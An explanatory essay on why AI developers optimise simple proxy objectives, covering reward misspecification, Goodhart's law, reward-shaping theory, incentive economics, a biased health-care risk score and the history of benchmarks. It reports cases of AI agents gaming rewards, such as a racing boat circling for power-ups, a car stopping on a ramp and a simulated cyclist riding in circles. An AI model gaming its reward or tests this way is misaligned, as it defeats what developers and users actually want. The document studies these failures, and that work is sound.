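# Why AI developers adopt simple proxy objectives, and the risks of doing so

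## What a proxy objective is and how it departs from the goal

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that AI developers optimise or report in place of what they actually want from a system. Developers need one because training and testing require numbers, and most of what people want from software has no ready numerical measure. For example, the owners of a video site may want viewers to be better off for having visited, but nobody can measure that well, so the engineers count clicks and minutes watched. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) opens with a recommender system of this kind and explains that designers use a proxy because it is easier to measure or easier to optimise than the real goal.

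The target is what the designer or user wants, and the proxy is the number used in its place. Misspecification is a difference between the two that changes which behaviour scores best. For example, a proxy that gives every behaviour half its true value differs from the target but is not misspecified, because the same behaviour still scores best.

Much of the research on proxies concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number for what it did, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the total. The rule that assigns the numbers is the reward function. A programmer can write one by hand, perhaps with extra rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning (reward shaping). No formula can grade a piece of advice, so developers of language models often train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer, and use its prediction as the reward.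 Where a fixed check exists, such as a known answer or a software test, its result can serve as the reward, called a verifiable reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score on the proxy through behaviour that does not serve the target. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known case in which a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course.

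### Training on a proxy and reporting one

Developers also use proxies to compare systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by benchmark score or users' votes. A benchmark's quality depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its makers claim it measures.

The same flaw can do different damage in a reward function than in a benchmark. During training, an algorithm makes a very large number of small adjustments in whatever direction raises the reward, and it can sacrifice anything the reward leaves out. A benchmark score may play no part in training, but people still optimise for it when researchers keep the variants that score higher and customers choose from the top of the table. This pressure is slower, but it adds up over years and across many research groups. A bad reward function tends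 to produce a system that behaves badly, while a bad benchmark may mislead people about which system is best without changing any of them. A developer can easily turn a benchmark into a reward function by training directly on its scoring rule.

A system's bad behaviour does not by itself prove that somebody picked a bad proxy. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, distinguish misspecification from a model's failure to satisfy its own training objective. A model has limited capacity and learns from a finite sample of data, and training stops before it reaches the best possible solution, so the result will depart somewhat even from a perfect objective. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to associate foliage with insects and could then fail on insects against other backgrounds. The fault lay in the unrepresentative training photographs, not the scoring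 rule.

### Three ways to get a proxy wrong

Pan and colleagues sort misspecified rewards into three types and illustrate all three with road traffic. Researchers still cite this classification, for instance in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026).

Misweighting means that the reward includes the right factors but gives them the wrong relative weights. Suppose a city wants short commutes and wants cars to accelerate less, to cut carbon emissions. If the reward counts both but gives acceleration too little weight, the policy that scores highest will produce more emissions than the city would accept.

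In an ontological misspecification, the proxy and the true reward are meant to capture the same concept but use different quantities to do it. For example, the city judges congestion by commute time, but the proxy reward measures average speed. Pan and colleagues trained a car to merge from a ramp onto a highway, in a simulator where the other cars followed a model of human driving. Smaller neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks learned to stop on the ramp. Stopping raised the average speed because the highway cars, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to make room. But the average commute got longer because the car on the ramp stayed stopped.

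A proxy has an error of scope when it measures the right thing over too small an area. A city that cannot afford to monitor every road might measure speed only on its highways, and so push congestion onto local streets.

The same team built nine flawed proxies across four simulated settings (traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid) and trained agents on each. Five of the nine led to a drop in true reward. That figure is not an estimate of how often developers' proxies fail, because the researchers made these proxies wrong on purpose. A plainly wrong proxy can still be harmless. The proxy with too small a penalty on acceleration did not reduce true reward. Neither did a Riverraid proxy that rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, when the true measure was the game score. Larger networks typically shot less, but they survived much longer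 and collected points along the way.

Training on the proxy could also lower the true reward when the two were positively correlated, as they were in most of the settings. This did not happen with the most closely correlated pairs, so checking the correlation beforehand is somewhat useful, but a designer could not have relied on a fairly strong positive correlation to rule out the problem.

### Goodhart's law and a worked example

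In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The observation is now usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", where "target" means the number people aim for, called the proxy above. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) illustrates this with exams. Marks track knowledge fairly well by default, but students with strong enough incentives may find ways, including cheating, to raise their marks without understanding any more.

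*Embedded Agency* (2019), following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The mildest is an imperfect correlation between the proxy and the goal. For example, a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone gets tall players, who are not always the best ones. In a worse one, optimisation pushes a system outside the range where the correlation held, often with little or no warning.

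A small calculation shows how a proxy can help at first and do harm later. Let the true value be √a + √b, where a and b are the amounts of effort devoted to two things people care about. Each extra unit of effort on either adds less value than the one before. At most 100 units are available in total, and the proxy counts only √a. The system starts at a = b = 10. It raises a by using spare effort until none is left, then by taking effort away from b.

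| a | b | Proxy (√a) | True value (√a + √b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 10 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 95 | 5 | 9.7 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

As a grows to 90, the proxy is a good guide and the true value doubles. Then the budget runs out, and the only way to push the proxy higher is to drain b. That last stretch adds 0.5 to the proxy and takes 2.6 off the true value. The proxy's formula did not change at a = 90; the spare effort simply ran out. Somebody who watched only the proxy would see a line that keeps going up. (The best division is 50 and 50, worth 14.1, and optimising √a does not lead there.)

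*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the general case, in which people value several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the proxy covers only some. In its recommender example, the attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers include revenue and engagement quality in the proxy and leave out well-being, which is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimizes the proxy, overall value rises, levels off and then falls, ending in a loss whichever two attributes the designers include.

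They also prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy for long enough leaves people arbitrarily badly off. One of the conditions is that a neglected attribute can fall very low. The worked example does not meet it because √b cannot go below zero, so the true value stops falling at 10, which is still better than the 6.3 at the start. If the logarithm of b replaced √b, reducing b towards zero would lower the true value without limit. The harm from over-optimising a proxy therefore depends heavily on what the designer left out and how bad that can get.

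*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses the law statistically. It distinguishes a weak form, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Which form holds depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. If very large gaps are not especially rare, a top score is more likely to reflect a large error than a good result, and harm becomes more likely.

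To stop in time, a developer would need to know when further optimization of the proxy will start to lower the true value. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate this turning point in advance. It is easy to find in the worked example only because the formula for the true value is given, and a developer who had that formula would not need a proxy. Karwowski and colleagues are more hopeful. They derive a stopping rule and prove that it avoids the decline, though the proof is for environments with a finite number of states and actions, which are much simpler than a product with millions of users.

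### What the theorem on reward hacking proves

Skalse and colleagues asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy at all. Their answer uses the notion of a policy, a rule that fixes how a system acts in each situation. A stochastic policy may leave some of its choices to chance. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under the first reward function, and J₂(π) for the total under the second. The two functions are hackable with respect to each other if there are policies π and π′ such that

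J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The proxy and target functions are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise one function and lower the other. If no switch between policies does this, the functions are unhackable, and a gain on the proxy never comes with a loss on the target.

The main result is that, over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant, meaning that it gives every policy the same total reward. Neither case helps a designer much, because a system learns nothing from a constant reward, and a reward that ranks every policy exactly as the target does is not a simplification of it in any useful sense.

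The proof relies on expected reward being linear in how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there. If two non-constant linear functions do not rank everything alike, there is always a direction in which one rises while the other falls. Because stochastic policies can vary by arbitrarily small amounts, there is always a nearby policy in that direction. The same argument applies even if only nearly optimal policies are considered.

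One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot follows fixed plans, since no plan that scores higher on it is worse for the owner. That proxy becomes hackable if the robot's behavior can involve chance. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true objective. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true objective, so the proxy ranks it lower even though it is better for the owner.

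However, it is hard to find the harm in this example. A robot trained to maximize the proxy will clean the attic and the bedroom, which gives the owner at least two points out of three. The theorem shows that there is a pair of policies where the one that scores better on the proxy is worse for the true goal. It doesn't show whether training would ever move from the better policy to the worse one, how often that happens with real proxies, or how much anyone would lose. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict and write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also counts reversals that nobody needs to worry about, such as a robot washing dishes when it could in principle have solved climate change instead. For any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there are useful pairs of proxy and true reward that are unhackable.

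Karwowski and colleagues tested how often training on a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They generated many small artificial environments, such as grids of at most 14 by 14 squares, and trained on proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below an earlier peak. They call the effect "common (albeit not universal)", which seems fair for what they tested. But they made the proxies by blending the true reward with a second, random one. Real developers choose their proxies, presumably with some care, and optimise them in far larger environments, so the rate in practice could be much higher or lower.

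*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes replacing this definition. In its account, a designer pictures ordinary behaviour and picks a number that tracks the target there. Average speed, for example, is a sensible measure of traffic as long as people drive the way they usually do. The paper therefore requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward under some baseline policy, and it counts optimising the proxy as hacking only when this leaves the true reward below that baseline. The two definitions can disagree, as the √a + √b example shows. The proxy is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition because it ranks (100, 0) above (90, 10), while the true value ranks them the other way round. But optimising the proxy raises the true value from 6.3 to 10, so it isn't hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Comparison with a baseline is more practical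 for judging developers, who usually have to decide whether to optimise a proxy or leave things as they are.

### What developers may know, and why they may go ahead

The claim that developers adopt proxies despite known risks can mean three things. Suppose a designer rewards a car for raising average traffic speed. She may know from Goodhart's law that proxies fail in general, which gives her no reason to trust average speed less than another proxy. She may know that this proxy is flawed because the average can rise while one car sits on the ramp. Or she may expect the particular harm, that the car she is about to train will stop on the ramp and strand its passengers.

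Showing that a designer knew proxies can fail takes different evidence from showing that she knew of a flaw in her own measure, or that she expected it to cause harm. A citation of the literature on reward hacking shows only general knowledge. A caveat about the measure, in a paper published before or alongside its use, shows knowledge of the flaw. Showing that somebody expected the harm requires a forecast, a warning from a colleague or a test result from before the release. A designer can also know about the flaw and reasonably doubt that it will matter. For example, a designer who tried average speed as the objective on one of Pan and colleagues' smaller networks would have seen the car merge normally.

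Knowledge alone does not explain a choice, either. At least four explanations fit a developer who adopts a flawed proxy and keeps it:

- Ignorance: the developer did not know about the flaw.
- Lack of a better measure: the developer knew, looked for something better and found nothing usable.
- A deliberate trade-off: a better measure existed, and the developer judged that it cost too much in money, time or performance.
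- A collective trap: developers would all be better off with a different measure, but none of them gains by changing alone.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention designer error, sources of value that are hard to measure, and high engineering costs as reasons for incomplete objectives. These roughly match the first three explanations. The trap differs because it involves several developers at once. Suppose two laboratories both report an old, flawed score, which is worth 2 to each. If both moved to a better score, each would get 3. If only one moved, it would get 1, because nobody could compare its results with anyone else's, and the one that stayed would still get 2. So both stay with the old score, even if they understand its flaw.

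The explanations also call for different remedies. Publishing the flaw helps against ignorance and does nothing for a trap. A better measure helps a developer who lacked one, but a developer who made a trade-off may turn it down if it is expensive. Six questions help to tell the explanations apart in a particular case:

1. What did the developers want?
2. What did they measure?
3. Why did they choose that measure?
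4. What did they know about its flaws at the time?
5. What followed?
6. Did they change course?

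## Engineering reasons for choosing a simple objective

### What it costs to ask people

To check whether a change improved a language model's answers, a developer can pay people to rate them. Suppose raters score each answer out of 100, ratings of each version have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each rating costs $1. The developer collects n ratings of the old version and n of the new one and compares the averages. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical error due to chance, is √(200/n). Researchers commonly treat a difference as real if it is at least twice its standard error. A 1-point difference meets that test at 800 ratings per version, so the comparison costs $1,600.

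Eight hundred ratings is a bare minimum. If the new version is better by exactly 1 point, the measured difference will fall short of 1 about half the time, and the developer will miss the improvement. Detecting a half-point improvement takes four times as many ratings and costs $6,400. A team that tests 20 changes a week at $1,600 each would spend about $1.7 million a year. A program that compares answers with a stored key costs almost nothing to run once it is written, and the team can run it after every change.

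Training needs far more judgements than testing does, because the system must receive a reward for every attempt. At $1 per rating, a million attempts would cost $1 million to rate, and training would have to wait for the raters. A reward model is attractive in practice because the developer pays for a limited number of human ratings once, and the model then predicts as many more as the training run needs.

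Cost is a good reason to use a cheap automatic score every day, but a weaker reason to rely on it alone. The same team could use that score to rule out most of its 20 changes and pay for human ratings only on the one or two it plans to release.

### Rewards that a beginner never reaches

In a game or simulation, a program can often detect success automatically, but a system rewarded only for success may still learn nothing. A robot that must make ten correct moves in a row, with four options each time, will succeed about once in a million attempts if it moves at random. Each failed attempt gets zero reward, whether it went wrong at the first move or the last. If the designer also rewards each correct move, about one attempt in four gets a reward on the first move.

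Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists sparse reward signals as one reason rewards are hard to write. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, report that well-designed reward shaping can speed up learning significantly, but warn that naive rewards can conflict with the behaviour the designer wants.

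Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows how the conflict arises with a bicycle on a line of four positions leading to a goal. Each move costs 1 point, and the last move, into the goal, earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each earlier move toward the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still costs 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back. Because there is no time limit, it can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

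Klassen quotes a 1998 paper by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who trained a simulated cyclist and rewarded it for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher in states that seem closer to success. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

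F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. In Klassen's example γ is 1 and the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back now carries a penalty of 3.

| Reward | Forward | Back | Forward and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 |
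| With a bonus for progress | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| With potentials | +2 | −4 | −2 |

The formula works because the potentials of intermediate states cancel along any route. When γ is 1, the extra rewards add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. Klassen gives the goal a potential of 9 as well, so a bicycle that starts from the farthest position collects 9 extra points by the time it arrives, however much it wanders on the way. When γ is below 1, the intermediate potentials still cancel, and the extra reward over an endless run comes to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, which matters because training usually stops short of the optimum.

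Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. A particular ad hoc bonus can still be harmless, but the designer has to check.

Even the safe form can make learning very slow. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for common learning algorithms it has the same effect as giving the system initial estimates of how good each state is, and bad estimates can delay learning greatly. The guarantee covers what the system would eventually learn but does not cover how long that takes. The ideal potential would be the true long-run value of each state, but if the designer already knew those values, the system would have little left to learn. In practice, designers use a rough guess. In one of Klassen's examples, where moves on a grid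 succeed 80% of the time, the guess is the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

The formula also preserves the original reward, so if that reward is a misspecified proxy, the shaped version leads to the same wrong behaviour, perhaps sooner. Some designers don't use the formula. Published reward functions for self-driving cars, for example, often contain ad hoc bonuses instead.

### Noise and distortion

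Human ratings in the $1,600 comparison are noisy, but if the raters are good judges, the ratings on average measure what the developer cares about. The automatic score has almost no noise but may measure something slightly different. Economists have studied the same choice in setting workers' pay. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by their distortion and risk. Distortion is how far the actions that raise the measure differ from those that serve the employer. Risk is how much the measure moves for reasons outside the worker's control. Baker argues that a trade-off between the two explains many puzzles in the design of pay.

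A neural network is not averse to an unpredictable income, so risk in the economist's sense has no direct counterpart in AI. Noise still means that the developer needs more ratings and training time. To see when a precise but distorted measure is worth using, suppose a developer has to pick the better version from each of several pairs. The true differences between the paired versions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the differences in their automatic scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the true ones.

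| Measure | Cost per comparison | Picks the better version |
|---|---|---|
| 50 human ratings per system | $100 | 65% |
| Automatic score | almost nothing | 75% |
| 800 human ratings per system | $1,600 | 85% |

On a budget of $100, the developer does better with the distorted score. The ratings become the better choice at roughly 190 per system, or a little under $400. Beyond that, spending more further reduces the noise in the ratings but does not reduce the distortion in the score. The correlation of 0.7 also applies to changes that engineers would have tried anyway. Once they start designing changes to raise the score, Goodhart's law suggests that the correlation will fall, and the ratings will then become the better choice on a smaller budget.

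### Workers with several tasks

Distortion gets worse when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Standard economic models of the time could not represent the opponents' fear because they had only one task, so more incentive meant more effort. When a job has several tasks, incentive pay also shifts workers' attention from one task to another.

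In Holmstrom and Milgrom's simplest model, a contractor renovates a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure care and attention to detail. The contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours for a flat fee and doesn't mind how they are divided between speed and care, because both are equally tiring. A job done with no care is worthless. They prove that under these assumptions the best contract pays a fixed wage, with no bonus for speed.

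For example, let the value of the job be the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. For a flat fee, the contractor works 40 hours and will split them 20 and 20 if asked, which gives a value of 400. Any bonus for speed makes an hour on speed worth more to the contractor than an hour on care. The contractor then spends every hour on speed, and the value drops to zero, even if the bonus leads the contractor to work ten more hours. This would happen even if the contractor did not mind risk and speed were measured perfectly.

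The assumptions are extreme, and the model becomes more useful when Holmstrom and Milgrom relax them. Go back to the teachers, and suppose that they do some of both kinds of teaching and that the test measures basic skills without error. Let B₁ be the value of an extra unit of basic-skills teaching and B₂ the value of an extra unit of higher-order teaching, and let k be the amount of higher-order teaching that each extra unit of basic-skills teaching displaces. The best bonus per unit of basic skills is then

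B₁ − kB₂.

With B₁ = 2, B₂ = 4 and k = 0.25, the best bonus is 1, half of what basic skills are worth on their own. With k = 0.75, the formula gives −1, and the school does better to pay no bonus. If teaching one kind of skill makes the other easier to teach, k can be negative. With k = −0.25, the best bonus is 3, more than basic skills are worth on their own. The employer therefore needs to know both that a measure leaves something important out and whether effort on the measured part reduces or increases effort on the rest.

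Training an AI system on a narrow reward may improve or worsen qualities that the reward doesn't measure. For example, rewarding a programming model for passing tests might also teach it to write clearer code, or it might teach the model to sacrifice clarity to pass them. Engineers can find out which by checking the code's clarity now and then during training.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main remedy, paying a flat fee, transfers badly to AI training. They assume that people enjoy work up to a limit, so a contractor on a flat fee still works. A system trained from scratch learns nothing if it receives the same reward whatever it does. Its developer can train less hard on the proxy but still needs some measure. Another of their remedies, restricting what workers may do instead of paying for results when performance is hard to measure, has a closer counterpart in AI. Roy's thesis investigates constraints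 on behaviour as a more direct way to specify what a reinforcement-learning system should do.

### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

Holmstrom and Milgrom describe employers who choose the best contract available, but real organisations often do worse. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a much-reprinted 1975 management article, collects examples. In one, an insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained but overpaid ones mostly kept quiet, so new employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Staff could have written to doctors to clear up doubtful cases, but that would have lowered another measure, the share of claims paid within two days.

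The complaints were real and easy to count, but they covered only half of the errors, because nobody had a reason to report the other half. An AI developer who counts users' complaints has the same problem with any mistake that pleases the user.

Two of the four causes Kerr suggests for such systems concern measurement. Managers are fascinated by simple, quantifiable standards, which may work in predictable parts of an organisation but tend to displace the real goal elsewhere. Managers also give too much weight to behaviour that is easy to see. For example, a university can count a professor's publications more easily than it can judge her teaching, and a basketball team can count baskets more easily than it can credit the passes that led to them.

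His other two causes suggest that not every mismatch is a mistake. One is hypocrisy, where the people setting the reward get what they wanted and only say they hoped for something else. The other is that a concern for fairness or morality may outweigh efficiency. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) go further, arguing that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to do it.

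A company may say that it wants its users to be better off but reward its AI system for the time they spend on the site. The company may be hypocritical and really want advertising revenue. In that case, time on the site may be quite a good proxy for what the company wants, and the mismatch is between the company's goal and its users' goals.

### Data that somebody has already collected

Using an existing number saves the developer from having to create one. Reinforcement learning researchers often reuse an entire objective. As Roy notes, most report results on established benchmarks that come with a reward function, so many have never had to write one. Using the same reward also makes papers comparable. In commercial software, the existing number is often one that the business already records for accounting.

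A well-known example comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs, and many choose the patients with software that assigns each one a risk score. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large teaching hospital. The programme was for patients who needed more care, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

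Cost was a reasonable first choice of proxy for illness. Sick people cost more on average, and insurance claims record each patient's costs in dollars. To measure illness directly, somebody would have to decide which diagnoses count and how to combine them. The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients.

But Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in costs than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because poorer patients face more obstacles to getting treatment. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had on average 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would have raised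 the Black share of the patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The manufacturer confirmed the finding in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients, in which Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

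A better measure was available, because the patients' records already contained the diagnoses it needed. The manufacturer's willingness to check the result and try a correction suggests that it had not understood the effect of its choice, though cooperation after the fact is weak evidence of what it knew before. Hypocrisy, in Kerr's sense, may also explain a little of the choice, since such programmes exist partly to save money, and a buyer who wants savings has some reason to look for expensive patients. The correction also relied on a proxy. A count of recorded illnesses misses people whom no doctor has diagnosed, likely including some of the same patients who have trouble getting care.

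### Who bears the harm

The patients the risk score missed did not choose the software and probably could not have known that it had ranked them. When a proxy harms people other than those who chose it, the choice can be profitable and still do more harm than good.

Suppose a simple objective saves a developer $200,000 compared with a better one, but leads to expected harm of $1 million. The developer bears a tenth of the harm, through refunds and lost customers, and users and bystanders bear the rest. The developer comes out $100,000 ahead, but everybody else loses $900,000, so the overall loss is $800,000.

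A developer in this position may know about the flaw. Even a study proving that the harm was exactly $1 million would not change the decision, so a developer who cares only about profit has little reason to pay for one. Kerr noticed something similar in companies that hire consultants. The managers who would have to evaluate a new programme are often the ones who persuaded the company to buy it, and many of them would much rather avoid a rigorous evaluation.

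If the developer bore more than a fifth of the harm, its share would exceed the $200,000 saving, and the better objective would be more profitable. Liability rules or customers who leave quickly could make the developer bear that much. Publishing the flaw could too, but only if it leads someone with influence over the developer to act.

### The case for simple proxies

Engineers can inspect a short reward function and work out what it rewards. For example, the reward for a driving system might be the distance covered minus a penalty for hard braking. If the car starts to behave oddly, an engineer can compute both terms and see which one the odd behaviour is raising. A reward model contains millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can work out what it rewards by reading them. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a similar reason, among others, for using fixed rules to train a reasoning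 model.

Readable rules make mistakes easier to diagnose but don't necessarily prevent them. The bicycle's bonus for progress was about as simple as a reward can be, and a few lines of arithmetic show that circling earns a reward. But Randløv and Alstrøm describe the circling as the outcome of their first experiments, which suggests that they didn't foresee it.

*Against Proxy Optimization* also gives a philosophical defence of using proxies, before arguing against relying on that defence too far. People often have to act when the true value is too complicated to assess, and a proxy at least lets them decide. On Neth's account, the proxy is the better choice if the cost of finding and maximising the true value is greater than the "ideal proxy loss", which is the difference between the highest achievable true value and the true value that results from maximising the proxy.

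In the earlier example with √a + √b, the best division of effort was worth 14.1 and maximising the proxy √a led to 10, a loss of 4.1. A developer who would have to give up more than 4.1 units of value to measure √b should keep the proxy.

Neth's main argument is that this reassuring result often fails. It fails under a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds when something the proxy omits is currently above its lowest possible level, and letting it fall to that level would make things worse than they are now, whatever else improved. In his example, an academic department measures its success by the number of papers it publishes. Publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant may be worthwhile, but publishing any number of papers with no significance is worse than what the department does today. When the condition holds and resources are limited, maximizing the proxy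 leaves people worse off than if they had never started optimizing it. The √a + √b example does not meet the condition, because the outcome with b at zero is still better than the starting point.

Both the defence and the objection are compatible with using a proxy for a while. Neth discusses a cautious strategy in which people optimise the best proxy they have, stop when things start getting worse, and look for a better one. They only need to know whether true value is rising or falling, not by how much. The developer with 20 changes a week might be able to tell from an occasional $1,600 round of human ratings, provided the raters can see the harm.

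## Publication reasons for competing on a shared score

An engineer building a product can pick whichever measure suits it, but a researcher who wants to publish needs one that reviewers and rival groups accept. The easiest measure to defend is usually the one those groups already use. Researchers therefore have a reason to compete on a flawed score even when they have the resources to use a better one.

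AI took the word "benchmark" from the computer industry. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how buyers ran the same program on several machines to choose one, a common practice by 1976. AI researchers adopted a similar idea in the 1980s, when American funders had good reasons to distrust them.

### How the common task method began

*Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's 2010 obituary of a pioneer of speech recognition, starts the story with John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories. In 1966 Pierce chaired a committee whose report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. In 1969 he published a letter about speech recognition that did even more damage. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," he wrote. He complained that people in the field built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and that nobody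 learned anything definite from them.

Jelinek's group at IBM turned the work into experiments by comparing algorithms on fixed training and test data, with a metric that a computer could calculate. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a speech programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and had all its groups compete this way. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, credit the plan to another DARPA manager, Allen Sears, who had a small budget in 1985 and wanted to measure what the agency got for its money.

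In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho calls this arrangement the common task framework and describes three parts: public training data, competitors who try to learn the same prediction rule from it, and a referee who automatically scores each rule on test data the competitors cannot see. DARPA also required competitors to share their methods, so the losers could learn from the winner.

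In Wayne's first competition, in 1987, a statistical model from the company BBN narrowly beat the only other entry, a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University. DARPA invited five more teams the next year, and BBN's model won again, this time clearly. According to one of the scientists who built it, linguists had previously dismissed such models as "dumb engineering".

The score was the share of words a system transcribed correctly. Omitting "not" lowered the score as much as omitting "the", although the first mistake may reverse a sentence's meaning. Koch and Peterson write that people acknowledged that the measure was crude, because it ignored meaning, idiom and a word's importance in the sentence. But it was good enough to show which of two very different approaches worked better, which years of argument had failed to do.

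### What funders, newcomers and reviewers gained

Before the competitions, DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work they paid for. Koch and Peterson cite a DARPA-commissioned history in which researchers avoided embarrassing one another in front of the manager, who looked for signs of progress in "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness". An error rate that falls every year is much better evidence of progress. Liberman notes that it also helped the agency justify steady funding for decades, before the technology had any very successful application.

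Newcomers gained a well-defined problem and the means to work on it. Few groups could afford to collect hours of transcribed speech alone. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers founded the Linguistic Data Consortium in 1992 because limited access to shareable data was holding the field back. In machine learning more broadly, the graduate student David Aha put several datasets online in a collection that became the UCI repository. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how it then became standard practice to rank algorithms on the test portion of such datasets.

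A shared score also let strangers judge one another's work. Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered a small community in which "everybody knew each other" and a demonstration impressed people if no machine had done such a thing before. Some said benchmarks became a way to track progress once the field had grown too large for people to follow through personal networks. A reviewer who doesn't know the author and has only an afternoon for the paper can still compare its score with the previous best. Koch and Peterson say that a record score eventually became necessary, but not sufficient, for acceptance at the major machine-learning venues.

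Liberman thinks the method worked. Many small improvements accumulated over several decades until speech recognition and machine translation became usable, without any major breakthrough, which many well-informed people had not expected. Liberman worked in the field and favors the method, but Koch and Peterson, who are much more critical of benchmarks, agree about the progress.

They complain that the field narrowed. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and analysed 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. Work on deep learning, which uses large neural networks, began growing rapidly in 2013, while work on the other methods they tracked stayed roughly level and so shrank as a share of the field. They argue that when only a record score earns a prestigious publication, the safest choice is a small change to the method that already holds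 the record. A principal scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power might bring smaller and smaller gains, "but at least you are guaranteed".

Machine-learning papers once commonly included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so shows which methods learn from little data. Tables of final accuracy have largely replaced it, and they don't penalize a method for needing a thousand times more data than another.

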